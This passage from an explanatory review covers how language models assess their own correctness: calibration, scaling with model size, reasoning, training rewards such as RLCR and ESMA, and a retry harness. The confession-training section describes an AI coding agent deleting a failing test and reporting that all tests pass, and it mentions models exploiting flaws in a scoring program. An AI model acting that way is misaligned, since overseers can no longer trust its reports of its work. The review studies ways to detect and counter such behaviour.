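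Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty with every method they tested, which they describe as an empirical scaling law. This is not necessarily an improvement, because uncertainty can fall when a model knows more or when it becomes more confident without knowing more. Telling these apart requires comparing the model's uncertainty with its errors. Two sizes per family are also too few to establish a scaling law.

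Liu and colleagues survey more studies and find that larger models generally do better on measures of discrimination, the M-ratio and introspection. They warn that the evidence comes either from models with fewer than nine billion parameters or from commercial models of undisclosed size, on unrelated tasks, so nobody knows whether the trend holds in between. They also note that small models tend to be overconfident on every kind of task, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

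Some forms of self-assessment may work only in models above a certain size. Liu and colleagues cite work by Advani in which prompts to reflect could worsen the performance of reasoning models with fewer than about seven to nine billion parameters. These models corrected some of their errors but introduced enough new ones to outweigh the corrections.

Xia and colleagues filled part of the gap in evidence on mid-sized models by testing models whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. To keep easy datasets and good methods from skewing the results, they compared each model's score only with scores from the same model family, dataset and method. Larger models were slightly better at keeping their confidence steady when only the wording changed and at changing it when the meaning did, but the trend was often inconsistent across methods and families.

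Xia and colleagues mostly confirm the link between size and calibration that earlier studies found, but find it weaker. They suggest the difference arises because earlier studies often measured confidence in only one way, such as by token probabilities. A result for one method may not hold for another, as the two signals in Qwen3 also show.

### Constant confidence and rising accuracy

A family of models can become better calibrated without getting better at identifying its own errors. For example, if four models report 90 per cent confidence in every answer and differ only in accuracy, the one whose accuracy is closest to 90 per cent is the best calibrated.

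| Accuracy | Errors in 100 answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors with confidence below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 98% | 2 | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 0 |

Calibration error falls from 0.30 in the first model to zero in the third, then rises in the fourth because its accuracy is higher than its stated confidence. A user who checked only the answers with less than 90 per cent confidence would miss every error from all four models, so the fall in calibration error does not show that self-knowledge improves with size.

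Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven openly available models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. One set of questions covered school science, and the other, TruthfulQA, targets common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 per cent for every model on both sets. Accuracy rose with size in all three model families while stated confidence hardly changed, so the gap between them narrowed and calibration improved.

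These are the results on the science questions for two of the families, before any adjustment:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
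| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the three Gemma models had average confidences of about 94, 95 and 96 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 26 to 89 per cent. The largest model's confidence was almost useless for finding its errors on these questions, but its AUROC on the misconceptions was 0.64, so it had some ability to recognise its errors.

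Discrimination improved with size in the Qwen family, but AUROC also tends to rise when a model is better at the task. Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of this effect. On the science questions, the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had an accuracy of 73 per cent and an AUROC of 0.54, the Qwen model with 3 billion had 75 per cent and 0.55, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion had 76 per cent and 0.54. These models come from different families, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that extra parameters improved discrimination beyond their effect on accuracy.

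Calibration is also easier to improve than AUROC without changing the model. Shen proves that adjusting confidence values without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. One such adjustment, Platt scaling, needs only two fitted numbers. By fitting them on 200 questions, Shen reduced the smallest Gemma model's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030, below the unadjusted error of the model with twelve times as many parameters. The adjustment presumably lowered nearly every confidence value to about 25 per cent, which is roughly how often the model is right but doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

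Shen then tested which models could answer without supervision under a statistical guarantee that no more than 20 per cent of their answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed, all of them with the two largest Qwen models. On the science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model could answer 99.8 per cent, so it passed because it was accurate, and selecting questions by confidence hardly helped. On the misconception questions, selecting by confidence helped somewhat. The same model answered 44 per cent of these questions and got 14 per cent of those answers wrong, compared with 21.5 per cent over the whole set. No model passed with a limit of 10 per cent.

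Comparisons between small models are easy to distort. In the version Shen used, all 817 misconception questions originally listed the right answer first, so a model that always chose option A would have scored 100 per cent. Shen shuffled the options before testing. The results also may not extend to the largest models. In Dai and Wang's experiments, GPT-5.2's stated confidence reflected nearly all the evidence behind its answers.

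### Uncertainty in long texts

Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what language models write. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied longer texts by comparing how uncertain a model is while it writes with how well it predicts what people write. They calculated both by averaging −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. This average is called the log loss, L, when people wrote the text, and the entropy, H, when the model generated it.

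entropy calibration error = |H − L|

If the error is zero, the model's uncertainty about its own text, measured as entropy, equals its log loss on human text. Base models are usually too uncertain by this measure. Their entropy is close to the log loss at the start of a text, but it rises as they continue, because they take their own slightly odd tokens as input and the text drifts further from their training data.

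Cao and colleagues measured this in four families of base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions. The error changed with size roughly according to

error ∝ (number of parameters)^b

For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent b was about −0.13 on articles and stories and −0.35 on code. For the older families, it was about 0 on articles and stories and −0.2 on code. At −0.13, a model with ten times as many parameters has 74 per cent of the error, and halving the error takes about 200 times as many parameters. At −0.35, halving it takes about seven times as many.

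The proposed explanation resembles the argument about birthdays by Kalai and colleagues. In a simplified model, a text goes off course whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Then the chance of generating such a token after training on m tokens is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

Cao and colleagues measured α at about 1.5 for code, for which the formula predicts an exponent of −0.33, and at about 1.1 for stories, for which it predicts −0.10. For encyclopedia articles, the formula predicts no improvement, because more training data makes some rare subjects familiar but also introduces new ones. For example, ten times as much training data will cover more nineteenth-century botanists well, but will also include many more who appear exactly once. The predictions are fairly close to the measured values,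 though Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are not enough to establish the connection.

Post-training can turn a base model that is too uncertain into an assistant that is too certain. Assistants made from these base models had lower entropy, and the largest had too little. Post-training also makes a model worse at predicting human text.

Entropy calibration concerns the overall level of a model's uncertainty. A model with poor entropy calibration could still be more uncertain about its false sentences than its true ones, so these results do not show that larger models are no better at telling the two apart. They do show that one kind of self-assessment improves far less than ability as models grow, since larger base models write better text but drift at nearly the same rate in articles and stories.

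### Three families that behave differently

Even if a larger model has a better signal of error, it may not act on it. Cacioli's battery includes three sizes from each of three families. These are the withdraw deltas (how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones) in the part on calibration, in percentage points:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30.1 (80 billion) | 21.8 (235 billion) | 11.2 (480 billion) |
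| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 (nano) | 22.4 (mini) | 27.7 (full version) |
| Gemma | 18.3 (1 billion) | 18.3 (12 billion) | 16.7 (27 billion) |

The measure falls with size in one family, rises in another and stays flat in the third. Cacioli concludes that no universal law connects size with this ability, which is reasonable, but the three trends are fragile. The largest Qwen model specializes in programming, so it differs from the others in more than size. When delta is averaged over five areas instead of one, that model has the highest of the three Qwen models, at 31.2 points, while Gemma falls from 21.0 points at 12 billion parameters to 10.9 at 27 billion. Only GPT-5.4 improved on both measures, and OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes.

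The calibration part has only 90 items. A model's withdrawal rate for wrong answers is calculated only from the items it got wrong, which may be few for a strong model, so differences of a few points between model sizes mean little.

Size made no visible difference on the eight items about the limits of a model's own knowledge. All 20 models, from Gemma with one billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2026, scored between 50 and 75 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size had little effect on whether models abstained from unanswerable questions. Larger models may still have a better signal of what they don't know, but if so, it did not show in their behaviour on these tests.

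### Longer reasoning

Written reasoning could help self-assessment by giving the model more evidence, such as a calculation that failed. It could also make a wrong answer look well supported. A study by Sha and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found the second effect. Long reasoning improved the models' accuracy but made it harder for them to assess their answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than the larger ones did, which Sha and colleagues attribute to the larger models' many intermediate steps. Training small models on the reasoning of large ones also made them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, however, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of task.

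Ou and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B both with and without written reasoning, which allows a broader comparison. The third signal in this table measures how much repeated answers to the same question agree.

| Task | Signal | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | P(True) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | Agreement | 0.76 | 0.88 |
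| School mathematics | P(True) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| School mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics | Agreement | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Programming | P(True) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Programming | Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Programming | Agreement | 0.48 | 0.45 |

With reasoning, all three signals improved in mathematics, but the model also solved far more problems, which would raise AUROC even without better self-assessment. On trivia, agreement became a better guide, while P(True) became a much worse one. One possible reason is that a model that has just argued for an answer rates that answer too highly, whereas an error in reasoning is likely to lead to a different answer on the next attempt. On programming, both of the model's own judgements got worse, though the margins of error were wide.

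Training a model to reason can also change how often it withdraws its answers. Cacioli tested two Qwen models with 80 billion parameters each, one trained to reason and one trained only to follow instructions. The instruction-following model had an average withdraw delta of 29.5 points. The reasoning model kept nearly all its answers, and its delta was 1.5. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. V3.2 kept 97.8 per cent of its answers in the calibration part of the test, while the reasoning model R1 withdrew almost everything, right or wrong. Training to reason therefore has no consistent effect on confidence, and neither reasoning model withdrew answers selectively. The Qwen pair is the better evidence because the DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning.

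R1 writes long reasoning, but Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Marjanović and colleagues in which it could not detect how long that reasoning was. Smaller models trained on R1's output did have a reliable estimate of how far through their reasoning they were, but researchers found it in the models' internals, not in their replies.

### Confident errors from one generation to the next

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), the best-known argument for the claim in its title, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided a question. Later ones, which had more parameters and more post-training, tried to answer far more often and gave many more answers that looked sensible but were wrong. People checking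 the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. The later models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not rely on them even for easy work.

This supports two of the pessimistic readings. Failures were more likely to be confident wrong answers, and people had trouble noticing some of them. The evidence is weaker on the effect of size, because the models' post-training changed along with their parameter counts. The decline in avoidance also need not mean that models lost an ability to recognize their own ignorance, since an early base model might avoid a question just by continuing with irrelevant text. The newest model compared was GPT-4, released in 2023.

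In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that makes the same trade-off easier to follow. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining counts as zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. Only three of the models tested at its release scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

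Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 13. It answered about 54 per cent of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time and otherwise abstained. Gemini 2.5 Pro had abstained at about the same rate, so the newer model made fewer errors in total because it answered more questions correctly. Cacioli's results fit this pattern, since the four Gemini models with blanket confidence came from both generations.

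This habit can change, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 showed by declining more questions. Companies also differ, since Claude Fable 5 beat the more accurate Gemini 3 Pro in the radiology test. These differences fit variation in post-training better than variation in size, and developers can adjust post-training without building a larger model.

### When errors become rare

As models become more accurate, their self-assessment becomes harder to study or improve, because researchers need examples of the models' errors. To collect 500 errors, they need about 1,250 questions if a model is right 60 per cent of the time, 5,000 at 90 per cent, and 50,000 at 99 per cent.

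Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that harder questions are only a temporary solution, because they are expensive and models soon get better at answering them. One set of a few hundred graduate-level science questions cost around $120,000. Within a year of the release of Humanity's Last Exam, the best models' accuracy on it rose from under 10 per cent to over 60 per cent. A probe trained almost entirely on correct answers may then rate every answer highly, including wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

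One solution is to make a model worse on purpose. Researchers tested this on three openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using easy questions that each model answered with over 90 per cent accuracy. They damaged a copy of each model, either by adding random noise to its processing or by training it to forget some of what it knew, then trained a probe on the damaged copy and used it on the original. On hard science questions, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained on the undamaged model, and they did only slightly worse on easy questions. This suggests that a model's uncertainty has a similar internal form whether it comes from damage or from real ignorance. Whether the method works on the largest models is unknown, because the experiment only imitated the conditions those models face.

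### Whether the limitation grows

Calibration on short answers usually improves with model size, which contradicts the pessimistic view, although in small models the improvement mostly reflects better answers. The evidence does not show a general decline in discrimination either, since results differ by model family, task and signal. The strongest form of the fifth claim, that size makes no difference to self-assessment, is also wrong. On trivia, for example, a larger Qwen3 model was clearly better at recognising its errors.

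The evidence better supports two other conclusions. Self-assessment often improves more slowly than ability, most clearly in the Gemma models, whose accuracy on science questions more than tripled while their confidence remained nearly useless for finding errors. The errors of more capable models can also be harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues found this with people, and experiments in which models checked one another's answers suggest the same. The share of errors that come with high confidence seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on its size.

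Slower improvement in self-assessment can matter even though the total number of errors falls. If a model's confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong, users can find errors only by checking answers at random. On average, they would need to check 2.5 answers to find an error at 60 per cent accuracy, but 50 at 98 per cent. At the higher accuracy, a user who has checked 30 answers without finding a mistake may reasonably stop looking.

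## Training models to judge their own answers

If users have to check 50 answers to find one error, a model that could flag its doubtful answers would save them a lot of work. Developers may be able to get such a model by training the same network for a different objective, without adding parameters or changing the architecture. Ordinary grading gives credit only for right answers, so it rewards guessing but not accurate self-assessment. Training can instead score the model's confidence along with its answer.

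How useful it is to train a model to judge its own answers depends on whether the skill carries over to questions unlike those in the training data, and on whether the model becomes less accurate or less willing to answer. Liu and colleagues cite Steyvers and Peters, who think people and language models may differ in how much training improves their metacognition and in whether that metacognition is general or task-specific.

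### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The first term adds one point if the answer is right, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

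If p is the true chance that the answer is right, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns it p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for stating 100 per cent and 0.45 for stating 50 per cent. An answer with a 20 per cent chance can earn no more than 0.04 on average.

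Without the point for a right answer, the reward would be the Brier score alone, and a model that accurately states its chance p of being right would average −p(1 − p). That is −0.21 for the answer with a 70 per cent chance, but zero for one that is certain to be wrong. Zero is the highest possible reward, so a model could get it by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could teach larger models to do this.

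Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in base-model training would bring the problem back. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, it would earn p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative whenever p is below about 65 per cent (at p = 0.5 it is −0.19), so the model would score higher by giving deliberate nonsense with zero confidence, which earns zero. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed one point, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

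The combined reward also favours discrimination. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives its confidence as 60 per cent every time earns an average of 0.36. Model B from the earlier example also gets 60 right, but it earns 0.495 because it correctly gives its chance of being right as 90 per cent on some questions and 15 per cent on others.

However, the incentive becomes very weak for a model that is almost always right. If its chance of being right is 98 per cent and it claims 100, it loses only 0.0004 on average. This adds to the problem that Hager and colleagues describe, in which an accurate model makes too few errors to learn from.

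### Results with the calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasoned in writing, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model with the ordinary reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

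One set of 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, then added irrelevant paragraphs to every question. They tested the models on similar questions and on six other collections covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error | AUROC |
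|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 per cent on both kinds of test, so it must have stated nearly complete confidence in almost every answer. This also explains why its AUROC was no better than chance. The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on similar questions and did not lower it on the other collections. It greatly improved calibration on both, although the error on the other collections was still large, at 0.21.

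The gain in discrimination is smaller than the gain in calibration. On the similar questions, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the RLCR model's stated confidence. So the ordinary model already had a useful signal that it did not report. A missing paragraph is also a reason for doubt that a model can detect from the text, without assessing its own knowledge. The results on the other collections are better evidence of a general skill, because most of those questions have no missing paragraph. There, token probabilities reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

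When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the benefit transferred less well to other subjects. On mathematical problems, the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On other subjects, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.60, and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward.

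Damani and colleagues also tried first training the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration on other subjects, with an error of 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8 per cent, four points below the untrained base model's. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its knowledge.

The written analysis of uncertainty contributed less to calibration than the reward did. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on the similar questions was 0.09 instead of 0.03, but the model used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

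A model trained with RLCR still answers every question, so a user or a program has to decide what level of confidence is too low. The model's confidence can also help choose between several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues got higher accuracy when they weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence than when they used an ordinary majority vote. But when the model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent, even though at most one could be true.

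### Teaching a model to say whether it knows

A model may need to judge its knowledge before it answers, for example to decide whether to search a library catalogue. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train models to do this with Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA). They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on the combination of the two replies.

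| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, saying "yes" earns 2p on average and saying "no" earns 1. It earns more by claiming to know the answer whenever p is above 50 per cent. That threshold may suit a quiz, but a doctor would want a higher one, which would require different rewards.

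Training usually adjusts a model's parameters by calculating how each one affected a single output. Park and colleagues say this cannot be done across two separate conversations, so they use an evolution strategy instead. They make many copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's parameters, and calculate each copy's reward. They then shift the model's parameters towards the changes that earned higher rewards, and repeat the process.

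To measure the result, they apply the d′ formula to the model's claims:

type 2 d′ = z(share of "yes" where the answer is right) − z(share of "yes" where it is wrong)

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know the answer to about 23 per cent of the questions it got right and 15 per cent of those it got wrong. After training, these figures were about 71 and 31 per cent. The other models improved too:

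| Model | Type 2 d′ before | Type 2 d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the same questions. The small models had an advantage because they had practised on trivia questions of this kind, but the comparison shows that a small model can learn to match much larger ones on a narrow test of self-assessment.

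The smallest Qwen model gives the clearest evidence because its accuracy hardly changed, and type 2 d′ tends to rise with accuracy. Part of its improvement came from making better use of a signal it already had. Before training, the probability it gave to the word "yes" had an AUROC of 0.67, but its replies had a type 2 d′ of 0.20, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. The replies therefore conveyed less than the probabilities behind them. After training, the probability's AUROC was 0.75, about what the replies' new type 2 d′ of 0.93 implies. So training improved the signal somewhat, but it improved the model's use of that signal much more.

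Park and colleagues found that applying only the largest 10 per cent of the parameter changes to the original 1.5-billion-parameter model was enough to raise its type 2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.75.

The skill transferred to three other collections of factual questions, on which the smallest Qwen model's type 2 d′ rose from 0.19–0.39 to 0.66–1.12. It also transferred when Park and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know an answer, an instruction they had not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter model's decision whether to answer matched its knowledge on 78 per cent of questions, up from 60 per cent. But it answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 51 per cent when it had to answer, so it also declined some that it could have got right.

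In another test, Park and colleagues taught the smallest model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, with almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model was not relying on familiar names. That conclusion may be too strong, because the model could have recognised the questions it had practised. It could then usually tell which answers it knew without checking whether an answer was available.

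Rewarding self-assessment alone made the model useless. It earned points only when its claims about whether it knew an answer matched its results, so it learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and to report that it did not know the answer. Those claims were almost perfectly accurate. A milder version of this training avoided the problem but still lowered answer accuracy from 42.9 to 35.7 per cent.

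Park and colleagues also tested two existing methods with different goals. One, which trains a model to state calibrated confidence, reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for ESMA. The other, R-Tuning, trains a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. It did well on its own measure, but the model's accuracy on direct questions fell from 43 to 21 per cent, and its type 2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. A negative value means that the model claimed to know the answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. So a model can become calibrated, or learn to abstain, without getting much better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

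### Training models to confess

Answers can have faults other than factual errors. For example, a coding agent may delete a test that its program fails and then report that all the tests pass. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after its answer, stating whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short.

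The confession has its own reward, which depends only on whether it is honest. Suppose the agent earns a point because its program appears to pass the tests. If it would lose that point by admitting that it deleted a test, training would teach it to stay silent. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the point and can earn more by telling the truth. Confession training therefore doesn't encourage the model to answer less accurately or less often, but it doesn't discourage deleting tests either. It helps because someone can read the confession and reject the work.

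Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations unlike its training, including ones that could lead it to invent facts or exploit flaws in a scoring program. Its confessions often reported faults that its answers had concealed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method is most likely to work on faults that the model can recognise. If the model invented a botanist's thesis title without any internal sign of doubt, an honest confession would not mention it.

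### A warm-up on random noise

Another method changes the start of training instead of the reward. *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026) proposes training a network briefly on random noise before training it on real data. NDTV reports that Cheon and Paik identify random initialisation, the usual practice of starting a network with random parameters, as a possible root of overconfidence. The method is inspired by the brain, which produces spontaneous activity before birth.

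Suppose a network has to sort pictures into ten categories. Before training, it has no basis for favouring any category and should give each a probability of 10 per cent, but its random parameters may strongly favour one. During the warm-up, it trains on meaningless images with random labels. The images don't help to predict the labels, so the loss is lowest when the network gives every category 10 per cent. It then begins real training with confidence at the level of chance, and can become more confident as it learns. In an earlier version of the work, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), Cheon and Paik report that confidence then stays close to accuracy throughout training, and that the network is less confident about kinds of data it has never seen.

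This would be a valuable form of transfer, since overconfidence does most harm on unfamiliar data. The case that a warm-up would help language models is weaker. KAIST, the Korean university where the work took place, lists generative AI among the expected uses in its announcement *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, but the work has not demonstrated this use. Large base models are already fairly well calibrated on some tests, and much of an assistant's overconfidence appears during post-training, long after any warm-up would have ended. Developers also could not add a warm-up to a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

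### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

A model could improve on any of these tests by learning to recognise its errors, or by learning to detect something simpler that usually accompanies a correct answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to find out which happens. They trained ten openly available models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them.

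The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also measured its consistency, which is how strongly it favoured any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. It does not depend on which option is right, as this imaginary example about the capital of Australia shows:

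| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the capital | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Model with a misconception | 2% | 94% | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Yax and colleagues added a small number of trainable parameters to each model, along with a probe on its last layer, and trained them to predict the model's accuracy. They held out whole topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, for testing. On these topics, the models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, while the probe's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model writes its stated confidence as text while the probe computes its prediction from the model's activations, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

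In science and medicine, however, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the unseen medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When this model consistently chose the same wrong option, it often predicted that it would be right. Its accuracy on many questions was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the chance level with four options.

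In arithmetic, the same model's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. The models had trained on easy additions and subtractions and on harder multiplications, and were tested on easy multiplications. When Yax and colleagues gave models trained on arithmetic the questions on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency again.

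They then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains only part of this pattern. The order of learning also fits this account. In science and medicine, the models learned to follow consistency early in training. Later, they learned how accurate they were on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the unseen topics.

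Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to a first-person view, because a model can read from its own state how firmly it favours an answer, whatever the question. They compare accuracy tracking to a third-person view. After months of watching someone work, a colleague may know that she is reliable on tax law and poor on pensions, but this says little about her French. Likewise, a model learns how accurate it is on familiar kinds of question, which doesn't help it judge its answers to other kinds. Moving the probe to the middle of the network left consistency tracking intact but mostly removed accuracy tracking. This suggests that the probe was not merely copying the option probabilities the last layer would produce.

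These experiments do not cover reasoning, open-ended answers or the largest models, and a model cannot answer questions while the added parameters are switched on. The transfer to unfamiliar topics is still useful because a model is more often right when it is consistent, so its predictions can identify many of its errors on questions it answers inconsistently.

They do not identify errors that the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues suggest that a falsehood learned as firmly as a fact can produce the same internal signal. They also cite experiments by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgements followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy, so people may have a similar limit.

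A better reward cannot remove this limit by itself. If nothing inside a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the calibration reward is highest when it states the same confidence for all of them. Training on the questions it got wrong could teach the model to state lower confidence on those questions, but not to recognise misconceptions that the training didn't cover.

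## Separate monitors, new architectures and the limits of self-knowledge

Besides training a model, engineers can change its network's architecture or the program around it. The smallest change is a harness that uses an existing model's stated confidence to make decisions. A larger one adds a separate component to monitor the model. The largest, which Golilarz and colleagues recommend, changes the architecture.

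### A harness that decides when to retry

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chances on a set of problems. (This is a different Cao from the one who studied uncertainty in long texts.) The models were right more often when they were more confident, but they did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. The researchers therefore built a harness to connect the two. It works as follows:

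1. The model rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to know how to solve the problem. The prompt forbids any calculation at this stage.
2. The model solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
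5. If there are several attempts, a separate verifier compares their reasoning and answers, without the ratings, and picks one.

The researchers fitted the classifier to each model's ratings on 100 problems with known answers. The model does the monitoring, but control rests with the harness, which applies a standard that people set using an answer key.

They tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions, which covered expert-level science, programming and problems with images.

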